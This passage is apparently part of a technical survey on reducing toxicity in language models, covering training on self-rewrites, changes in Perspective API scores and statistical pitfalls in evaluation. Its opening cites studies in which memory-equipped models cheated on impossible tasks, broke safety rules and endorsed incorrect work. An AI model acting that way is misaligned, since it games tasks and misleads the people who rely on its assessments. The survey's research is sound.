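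Both models in the memory study are small and date from 2024. Newer models may be better at staying polite after reading an insult, but they are not necessarily safer with a memory. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of harmless interactions that later cause problems, found that stronger Claude models cheated more on impossible tasks when they had a memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha and Gu, 2026) found that agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it, and that violations increased as memories accumulated. Neither study measured toxicity.

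*The Memory Trap* also suggests a possible drawback of detoxification. Agents that remembered a request to be kind later endorsed incorrect work. A lasting instruction to be polite could have the same effect, and a toxicity score would not show it.

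## Training a model on its own rewrites

Most of the methods above leave the answering model unchanged, so a system has to run the refinement loop for every answer. Developers can instead run the loop once over many prompts, collect the rewrites and train the model to write that way on the first attempt. This works only if a model can rewrite well and the benefit carries over to new prompts.

### Removing named words

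*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested the rewriting step alone by giving models perfect criticism. Each test sentence contained the words "nice person" and up to ten insults. The model had to remove one to three insults named in the instruction and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

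| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The researchers conclude that only the largest models use feedback accurately, but even these failed more than 60% of the time. The strict scoring may exaggerate the failures, since the target sentence in the published example also lacks a comma that the model had no reason to delete. A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reported almost the same success rates.

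The 2022 study also trained GPT-3 on rewrites, but of summaries, not toxic text. The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries, had a model revise them and trained GPT-3 on the best revisions. Judges then preferred its summaries to human ones 51% of the time, up from 19% before training. Training on the unrevised summaries instead raised the rate to 44%, so most of the gain came from training on model-written summaries, whether or not they were revised. When judges compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the summaries from the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points (p = 0.16).

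The same can happen in detoxification. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) trained models on text chosen to be unlike the output of a toxic model. This reduced Falcon-7B's toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic output in 25) from 60% to 42%. Training on ordinary GPT-2 text at the same learning rate (the size of each training step) reduced it to 46%. A study of training on rewrites therefore needs a control model trained on text that hasn't been rewritten.

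### Four rounds of revision

The first stage of *Constitutional AI* used self-refinement to produce training data on a large scale:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. The model receives a request to identify ways in which its answer is, for example, harmful, racist, toxic or illegal.
3. It receives a second request to rewrite the answer without that content.
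4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the new answer until there are four revisions. Each round uses a pair of requests picked at random from 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the criticism.

In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app for this, while the revision calls it an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

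The researchers used 182,831 provocative prompts, most of them machine-written. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 other requests. The paper is inconsistent about whether they trained on only the final revisions or on those from all four rounds, which would include earlier and probably more harmful versions.

A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers. Harmlessness rose with every revision, while helpfulness fell. The researchers also read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They warn that higher scores are less reliable, so the gains from later revisions are the least certain.

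They also tried asking for a revision without any criticism, which worked less well for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This fits the earlier evidence on moral self-correction that a model can write milder text without judging its draft well.

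In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model that had written its training data. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of harm, and less helpful than both. In a second stage, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a model's comparisons of answers.

### Self-reflective detoxification

Zhang and colleagues designed a similar procedure specifically for toxicity. Their "toxic signal" is a list of words, not a reading of the model's hidden states:

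1. The model continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and marks the toxic expressions in its own text. The 50 most frequent words in these expressions form the signal list.
2. The model continues new prompts, and a program checks each word against the list.
3. If a word is on the list, the same model answers yes or no to whether the text is toxic.
4. If it answers yes, it rewrites the text respectfully and continues from the new version. The toxic text and the rewrite form a training pair.

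The lists contain words such as "lazy" and "stupid", but two models' lists also include "not". Every word of a marked phrase counts, even the "not" in "are not capable of being civilized". The yes-or-no question in step 3 prevents such common words from triggering unnecessary rewrites.

The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to keep the core message. In one of its examples, students who are "lazy and don't want to work" become students who "may benefit from additional motivation". The rewrite is polite but still implies that the students lack motivation. A similar rewrite of a stereotype about an ethnic group could keep the prejudice and still get a low toxicity score.

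Zhang and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to text y, and π₀(y) the probability under the original model. For a rewrite w and a toxic text t, the quantity to minimize is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−βD)), where D = ln[π(w) / π₀(w)] − ln[π(t) / π₀(t)]

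and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to D. Before training, D is zero and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the toxic text, D is ln 4 = 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Only the difference matters, so training can also reduce the loss by making the toxic text less likely without making the rewrite more likely.

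### Results for four models

The researchers built the pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested the trained models on 4,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox, a set of rewrites written by people, and on DetoxLLM, a set generated by ChatGPT. They used Perspective API to score the outputs but not to select the training pairs, which avoids the circular evaluation in CRITIC.

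| Model | Training data | Toxicity rate | Highest score | Mean of top 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | None (untreated) | 39.5% | 0.968 | 0.900 | 1.85 |
| | ParaDetox | 27.8% | 0.924 | 0.811 | 4.57 |
| | DetoxLLM | 25.3% | 0.928 | 0.805 | 4.31 |
| | Own rewrites | 20.0% | 0.906 | 0.785 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3-8B | None (untreated) | 38.3% | 0.956 | 0.891 | 2.77 |
| | ParaDetox | 30.1% | 0.956 | 0.842 | 2.94 |
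| | DetoxLLM | 28.0% | 0.974 | 0.841 | 2.79 |
| | Own rewrites | 21.5% | 0.920 | 0.817 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None (untreated) | 33.7% | 0.944 | 0.864 | 5.38 |
| | ParaDetox | 16.3% | 0.911 | 0.759 | 5.28 |
| | DetoxLLM | 17.2% | 0.904 | 0.755 | 5.43 |
| | Own rewrites | 8.0% | 0.902 | 0.666 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untreated) | 37.1% | 0.968 | 0.894 | 2.11 |
| | ParaDetox | 33.6% | 0.950 | 0.844 | 3.57 |
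| | DetoxLLM | 30.7% | 0.933 | 0.837 | 3.52 |
| | Own rewrites | 13.7% | 0.904 | 0.769 | 4.82 |

Training on a model's own rewrites gave the lowest toxicity rate in all four cases. Perplexity rose for three models, but this may not mean the writing got worse, because the untreated text's perplexity of 1.85 is low enough to suggest that it was repetitive. The models kept their general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose by 0.1 to 4.3 points, and on school mathematics one model lost a point and another gained one.

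Zhang and colleagues attribute the preserved ability to training on self-generated text. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions, training on human-written answers made it much more likely to fulfil harmful requests than training on its own answers did.

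The lower toxicity rates may have other causes, however, because the models' own rewrites came from ToxiGen, like the test prompts, and the other two training sets did not. On prompts from ParaDetox, training Llama 3.2-3B on ToxiGen rewrites lowered its toxicity rate only from 9.2% to 7.3%, a 20% reduction, compared with 76% on ToxiGen.

In the ParaDetox test, the researchers also trained the model on its own rewrites of ParaDetox text and compared this method with COUNT, another training method. The toxicity rates were 6.38% and 6.63% respectively, a difference of about ten outputs in 4,000. An unpaired test gives p = 0.65, so the difference does not show that either method is better.

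The learning rates differed too. For Llama 3.2-3B, the rate was ten times as high with its own rewrites as with ParaDetox. The learning rate can have a large effect. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, OPT-6.7B trained on the same detoxifying text had a toxicity probability of 55% at a low learning rate and 28% at a rate five times as high, even though the higher rate was used for fewer training steps. But for Llama 3-8B, the learning rate was lower with its own rewrites than with either alternative, and the rewrites still led by 6.5 points, so a higher learning rate can't explain that result.

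### Would another training run agree?

Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Zhang and colleagues report one result for each combination of model and training data, with no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. Testing on 4,000 prompts makes the estimate for each trained model precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would differ in another run.

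Let s be the standard deviation of the toxicity rate across runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × s, so it is significant at the 0.05 level only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s. The table shows how small s would have to be for each model's lead over the better of the two alternatives to be significant.

| Model | Lead of own rewrites | Significant if s is below |
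|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Llama 3-8B | 6.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 8.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0 points | 6.1 points |

Fraser and colleagues measured this kind of variation by training five models per setting, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. Five runs typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point range implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. With that much variation, only Qwen's lead would be significant. But this was the worst case, the models had ordinary instruction training, and part of the spread came from random differences between answers.

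Other studies report less variation, but they may not have measured the same thing. Lu and colleagues give standard deviations of 0 to 4 percentage points over five runs, and *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports differences of 0.6 to 1.2 points between two seeds. The untreated models in both studies varied by similar amounts, which training can't explain, so much of the reported variation probably comes from sampling the outputs.

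The four leads together are stronger evidence than any one of them. Their average is 9.3 points. Even if s were 3.9, the standard error of this average would be 3.9 × √2 / √4 = 2.8 points, so the average would be more than three standard errors above zero. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but it could easily explain the smaller leads.

Differences between test sessions may be a bigger problem. The untreated Llama 3.2-3B has a toxicity rate of 33.7% in the main results but 26.8% in a later comparison with another method. This 6.9-point gap is too large to be sampling error with 4,000 prompts, and it exceeds two of the four leads. The paper doesn't explain it. Perplexity is 5.38 in both places, which is consistent with the same texts receiving different toxicity scores on two occasions.

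### Rewrites compared with prompted self-correction

Zhang and colleagues also compared their rewrites with text from a moral self-correction prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step before giving a safe reply. On 3,000 prompts, self-correction produced toxicity rates of 0.15% for Llama 3.1-8B, 1.25% for Llama 3-8B and 0.07% for the other two models. The new method's rate was 0.00% for all four models.

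For three of the models, the difference is about two to five texts, too few for an exact McNemar test to be significant. Only Llama 3-8B, with about 37 toxic texts, shows a clear advantage. The researchers did not train a model on the self-corrected text, so the comparison doesn't show which data would produce the less toxic model.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Detoxification for LLM* that the method used to rewrite training data greatly affected how toxic the trained model was. They had a Qwen model rewrite a hate speech dataset, then trained GPT-2 XL on the result. With rewrites from a prompt alone, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell only from 54% to 48%. It fell to 26% when the rewriting step also suppressed words favoured by a deliberately toxic model. The full method, which also chose among several rewrites, reduced it to 18%, but the share of distinct two-word sequences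 in the trained model's output fell by about half.

### Extremes in larger samples

Like expected maximum toxicity, the highest score and the mean of the top 50 tend to rise with the number of texts. The top 50 of 4,000 texts are the worst 1.25%, while the top 50 of 20,000 are the worst 0.25%. For the rewrites by Llama 3.2-3B, the mean of the top 50 was 0.167 with 3,000 prompts, 0.207 with 6,000 and 0.259 with 20,000, although the toxicity rate was 0.00% each time.

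Every model in the main table answered the same number of prompts, so differences in sample size don't bias the comparisons. But a model's highest score depends on a single text. With DetoxLLM data, Llama 3-8B's highest score rose from 0.956 to 0.974 even though its toxicity rate fell by 10 points. The mean of the top 50 is more stable, but a fixed percentile would be easier to compare across studies of different sizes.

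### The cost of training and of refining every answer

Zhang and colleagues took 3.0 hours to process 3,000 prompts with Llama 3.2-3B and 6.5 hours with Llama 3.1-8B. At the same speed, the larger model would need about 43 hours for the full set of 20,000. Fine-tuning takes additional time, though Lu and colleagues needed only about two hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, the model needs one call per answer, while a refinement loop with separate criticism needs at least three.

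If refining one answer takes as long as processing one training prompt, training takes less total time than refinement after slightly more than 20,000 answers. A public chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a small research project might not. A refinement loop is also easier to change. If the definition of toxicity changes, the loop needs only a new instruction, while a trained model needs new data and another training run.

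Training also achieved only part of the reduction in toxicity that rewriting did. At most 0.02% of the rewrites scored as toxic, but the models trained on them still produced toxic text for 8.0% to 21.5% of the test prompts. The first figure somewhat understates the toxicity left after rewriting, since it leaves out any toxic text that the model failed to notice and never rewrote. A developer could also run the loop on the trained model's answers, which would require all the computation of both methods, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

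## The toxicity scorer that changed and is closing

In the training experiment above, one untreated Llama model had two quite different toxicity rates, possibly because the scorer, Perspective API, changed between sessions. Jigsaw has retrained it several times, sometimes without an announcement, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Most of the toxicity results so far come from this scorer, so its changes limit which results we can compare.

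### How Jigsaw trained the scorer

The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had faced abuse in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and Jigsaw's own publications to reconstruct how the early versions worked:

1. Jigsaw collected comments, including some from discussions between Wikipedia editors.
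2. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They did not see the rest of the conversation.
3. Jigsaw combined the ratings into one label per comment.
4. A neural network learned to predict the label from the words.

The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the raters' instructions let them apply the label if either condition held. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the model therefore learned a broader concept than the one its users read about.

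*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later generation of the model, which is a single network for many languages. It processes text byte by byte instead of word by word, which helps it detect misspelled or disguised insults. Its training data included 38 million records, mostly English, from comments that users had sent to the service and people had then labelled. Jigsaw stored such comments unless the sender opted out, so outputs that researchers submitted for scoring could have become training data for later versions.

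### What a score of 0.5 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, the score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. It does not measure severity. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat that only some readers understand, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 does not mean the text is a third less offensive.

Even the likelihood is hard to take literally. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, whereas in most real text the share is far lower. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability on the balanced data, and that a share π of the texts in a new study is toxic. If the two sets are otherwise alike, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text with this score is toxic:

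odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

With a score of 0.8 and a toxic share of 4%, the odds are 4 × 0.042 = 0.17, or a probability of 14%.

The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention. Surana and colleagues still followed it in 2026, but a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on ModsysML's site suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data. The choice of threshold can change which method looks better. Suppose that two methods each produce 100 outputs. Method A has ten that score between 0.5 and 0.7 and two above 0.9, while method B has four and five in those ranges. B has the lower toxicity rate at a threshold of 0.5 (9% against 12%), but A has the lower rate at 0.9 (2% against 5%). Reporting the rate at several thresholds would reveal this without scoring the outputs again.

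### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the scorer had changed. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from 2020 or earlier. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, but the drop in these counts is 46%.

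Many of the largest changes corrected mistakes. The score for the prompt "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a harmless question about an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer version was probably better, but its scores still aren't comparable with the old ones. About 98% of the prompts that changed category became non-toxic, so later studies tend to report lower toxicity for the same text.

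Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. The benchmark was only about six months old, yet the toxicity rates of 13 models had changed, and 24 models changed rank. The rate for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its rate of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models' scores had improved.

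The most worrying case for detoxification research is UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's output during generation. Its developers published it in late 2022 and took their baseline results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA outputs a few months later, expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. This 9.6-point drop is almost four times Self-Correct's 2.5-point lead over the older method Quark. The Quark figure also came from an earlier publication, so changes in the scorer could account for part of that lead.

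### A highly significant drop without any change

Suppose that an older paper reports a mean toxicity score of 0.29 for 1,000 baseline texts, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A new "method" returns every text unchanged. The updated scorer gives these texts a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.22. These are the real figures for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts before and after rescoring; only the sample size is invented. A researcher who copies the old baseline would calculate

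SE = √(0.27²/1000 + 0.22²/1000) = 0.011, and t = 0.10 / 0.011 = 9.1

The p-value is far below 0.001 even though the texts are identical. The test correctly rules out chance, but the difference comes from the scorer. A larger study would make the mistake look more convincing, with a t-statistic of about 29 for 10,000 texts.

An outdated baseline can also hide that a method makes texts worse. The second method in the table makes the texts slightly ruder. Its mean score on the new version of the scorer is 0.22, with the same standard deviation of 0.22.

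| Method | Baseline | Baseline mean | Method mean | Drop | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Copied from older paper | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 9.1 |
| Changes nothing | Rescored | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Makes texts ruder | Copied from older paper | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 6.4 |
| Makes texts ruder | Rescored | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.03 | −3.0 |

The remedy is to score the texts from both conditions at the same time with the same version of the scorer. Sending them in random order also helps, because an update during scoring would then affect both conditions about equally. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their texts, scores and scoring dates, and to treat scores as outdated if the texts are unavailable. They also recommend rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model is added to a benchmark. If the control set's scores have changed, all the older models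 need rescoring.

Researchers should also rescore the prompts. Many studies report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts but sort the prompts by their 2020 scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues sorted them by new scores instead, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. The scoring settings must also match. HELM uses the score of the first passage that the service evaluates separately, while RealToxicityPrompts uses the score of the whole text, so the two scores can differ even on the same day.

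### What the closure leaves behind

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind and it wants to work on other problems. It offers users no help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to add a Perspective API score to an old comparison or check a published score. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers will need the texts the old method produced, so that they can score both methods' texts with a different classifier.

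Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 were critiques. The review finds that many researchers applied the score to things it was never meant to measure. For example, on tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

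The review also collects evidence of bias. Perspective API too often gives high scores to African-American English and to slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. It rated an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw knew about one cause early on: its slides show a naively trained model scoring "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82, because comments that mention frequently attacked groups are more often toxic in the training data. Jigsaw added harmless Wikipedia text that mentions these groups, but later studies still found the problem. Outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were.

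The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but a chatbot's answer can easily exceed it. If refinement adds a long, polite introduction, an insult could move past the limit and the score would fall.

The review is a position paper that focuses on failures. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. They also report that Perspective API detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, though all of them did poorly.

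To preserve a record of how the scorer rated texts, the researchers ran it on 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. The service has no public version number, so each record includes the time of the query instead. The scoring took from May to August 2026, and an unannounced update could have occurred during that time. The archive shows how the scorer rated existing texts in 2026, but it can't be used to score the output of a new method. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only for historical comparison.

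They also set out ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical:

- Every result should name a fixed version of the tool.
- The documentation should state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- The tool should take into account who is speaking, to whom and in what context.
- The score should reflect how far people agree about a text.
- The developers should report accuracy separately for each language.

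The other five requirements concern governance. The tool should be independent of the companies whose models it evaluates, open to inspection, subject to outside audits, and funded by more than one institution. Affected communities should also help define toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no existing classifier meets even the first two technical requirements together.

### Replacement scorers

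Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, avoids silent updates if researchers keep a copy of the model and name its version. But its training data came from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and probably some of the same errors. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18. Its developers also warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intention.

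Detoxify also distinguishes poorly between very toxic texts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that it gave a wide range of them nearly identical scores of 0.995 or more. A rewrite that turns a violent threat into an ordinary insult could leave such a score almost unchanged.

OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has the same weakness as Perspective API, since OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name that users call. Guard models such as LlamaGuard are open and take their definition of harm from a prompt. This makes them more flexible, but two studies with different prompts may measure different things, so researchers need to publish the prompt along with the model version.

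A general language model can also act as the judge. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows why getting the overall toxicity rate right is not enough. It adjusted three open models so that each flagged about 7.5% of comments, the same share as the reference labels. Their agreement with those labels was still weak, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.30. Kappa (κ) is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge and the reference labels both mark a share π of texts as toxic, the judge finds this share of the toxic ones:

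π + κ × (1 − π)

With π = 0.075, the three models found only 27% to 35% of the toxic comments, and an equal number of false alarms offset the misses in the total flagged. A refinement loop that relied on such a judge would leave most toxic texts unrevised.

### Correcting a toxicity rate for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge is wrong, we can correct the toxicity rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of toxic texts that it flags, and its specificity q₀, the share of harmless texts that it passes. If θ is the true toxicity rate, the judge flags on average

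p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

The first term counts correct flags and the second false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that a judge flags 12% of 1,000 answers. People have also labelled 200 toxic and 200 harmless answers, of which the judge classified 80% and 95% correctly. The corrected toxicity rate is

θ = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

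The standard error has to include the uncertainty about the judge. With n test answers, m₁ labelled toxic answers and m₀ labelled harmless ones, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.023

The 95% interval therefore runs from 4.7% to 13.9%. Without the correction, it would run from 10.0% to 14.0%, which is narrower but leaves out the most likely value. Almost two thirds of the variance comes from the 200 harmless answers, so labelling more of those would reduce it most. When toxic output is very rare, the correction can give a negative toxicity rate. This would happen if the same judge flagged 4% of answers, because it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

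The error rates must be shares of the truly toxic and truly harmless texts, but studies often report other rates. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a person checked a language model's labels for 5,000 conversations between programmers. Seven of the 200 "toxic" labels and four of the 4,800 "non-toxic" ones were wrong. These are shares of the model's labels, so they don't give its sensitivity. With these error rates, its sensitivity would be about 92% if it labels 1% of conversations toxic, but only 54% if it labels 0.1% toxic, because the few mistakes among the "non-toxic" labels would then make up a large part of the toxic conversations.

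Comparing two conditions is riskier than correcting a single rate. If the judge is equally accurate on both, the true difference is the measured one divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1. In the example, a measured drop of 3 points would correspond to a true drop of 4. But refinement may change how easy toxicity is to detect. Suppose 10% of answers are toxic both before and after refinement, but the refined ones are worded more politely, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. It will flag 12.5% of the original answers and 9.5% of the refined ones. Correcting both figures with the original error rates gives 10% and 6%, even though the true rate is 10% in both cases.

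*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse case on real data. On biology questions, one judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models produced a corrected estimate that favoured the wrong model with confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and checking whether it differs. For a refinement study, this means people have to label samples of both the original and the refined answers.

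## Comparing a claimed change with no change at all

Researchers can find some measurement errors without human labels by running the whole comparison on an unchanged model, treating one measurement as "before" and another as "after". The true difference is zero, so any difference they find is noise. A claimed reduction in toxicity has to be clearly larger than the differences this null control produces.

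### The frozen model in Phantom Gains

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds on maths problems. As a null control, they put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. This copy can't learn or forget anything, so any change it shows is an error.

In one test, the frozen model answered the same 200 maths problems twice. Six answers changed from wrong to right, and nine changed from right to wrong. Without this control, the same figures for a trained model could have looked like evidence that training destroys more ability than it adds.

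The model's verdicts varied between runs even at temperature 0, which should give the same answer every time. One cause is that servers process several requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. Of the 200 verdicts, 16 changed with 64 requests at once, and four still changed with one request at a time. Studies that run their models at temperature 0 therefore need a null control too. When the researchers drew 128 answers per problem and used the share that were correct, the false changes in the first test fell from 15 to one.

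A second measure counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. On a harder set of problems, the frozen model "newly solved" 7 of 25. It solved each of the seven exactly once in 128 attempts, so requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero and seemed to correct the measure.

However, that zero came from a single comparison. The study evaluated the untrained model eleven times, once at the start of each training run. These evaluations form 11 × 10 = 110 before-and-after pairs, and across them the stricter measure still falsely counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly solved. One self-trained model newly solved 1 of 21 problems, or 4.8%, which would look like progress against a null of zero but is slightly below the untrained model's 5.8%.

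The size of the null is an estimate. With only four of the eleven evaluations, it could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. It took nine evaluations to keep it within two percentage points of the result from all eleven.

Xu and colleagues replaced the measure with an exact test for each problem, which compares the trained model with all eleven evaluations of the untrained model combined. To check the test, they held out each of those evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from the trained model. None of the eleven checks showed a false improvement, but the false-alarm rate per check could still be as high as 24%, because even at that rate all eleven would come out clean about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The test could also detect real change. Training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely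 or never solved, while self-training improved at most two.

When a detoxification study counts answers that went from toxic to clean, some of these changes are due to regression to the mean and would happen without any refinement. A null control would measure how many of these changes to expect. To run one, the researcher draws two sets of answers from the baseline model, labels the second set "refined" and applies the same selection, scoring and tests as in the real comparison.

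### A ten-point fall that disappeared

The audit also tested whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by ten points, a difference of one prompt. The drop was in line with earlier reports that such training weakens safety, but it disappeared on 50 prompts.

Xu and colleagues ran the larger test three times on the same saved models, with four answers per prompt. The table shows the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, for two kinds of self-training. One trains the model on its correct answers, and the other trains it on answers that agree with the majority of its attempts.

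| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority answers | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The 11.5-point fall is statistically significant (t = −2.79, p ≈ 0.007), but neither of the other runs confirms it. The models were identical in all three runs, so only the sampled answers differed. A team that ran the test only once and got the second result could have published it as a safety finding.

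With 50 prompts, the test had 80% power only for changes of about 11 points or more. The researchers therefore don't claim that self-training is harmless, only that any change is smaller than about eleven points. Low power alone doesn't justify this bound, because a test can miss an effect without ruling it out. But the three runs together do roughly support it. For majority answers, the average change is −4.5 points, and each run has a standard error of about 4 points. All three runs used the same prompts, so their average could be almost as uncertain as a single run. Even then, the one-sided 95% limit is

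−4.5 − 1.68 × 4 = −11.2 points

Detecting a change of five points would take about 50 × (11 / 5)² ≈ 240 prompts.

Ten prompts are also too few for the usual standard error formulas. If a model refuses all ten, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, as if the true refusal rate were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples.

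### Noise from prompts and noise from outputs

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, because another equally good set would have given a different result. Prediction noise comes from the outputs, because the model could have answered the same prompts differently. If A and B are the scores of two models or methods on a prompt, the variances add up:

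total variance of A − B = variance of the average difference across prompts + average variance of the difference within a prompt

The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Pairing removes the data noise that both methods share. Averaging several outputs per prompt reduces only the prediction noise.

Wang's example compares two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming questions in the HumanEval test. The table shows how large a difference has to be for p to fall below 0.05.

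| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer each | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Either technique alone lowers the threshold to 8%, and using both lowers it to between 2% and 4%. The test would still miss a true difference exactly at the threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be 2.80 standard errors, or about 3% to 6%.

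The combination works well because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in Wang's comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. But all of these tests scored answers as right or wrong, so the pattern may differ for toxicity scores.

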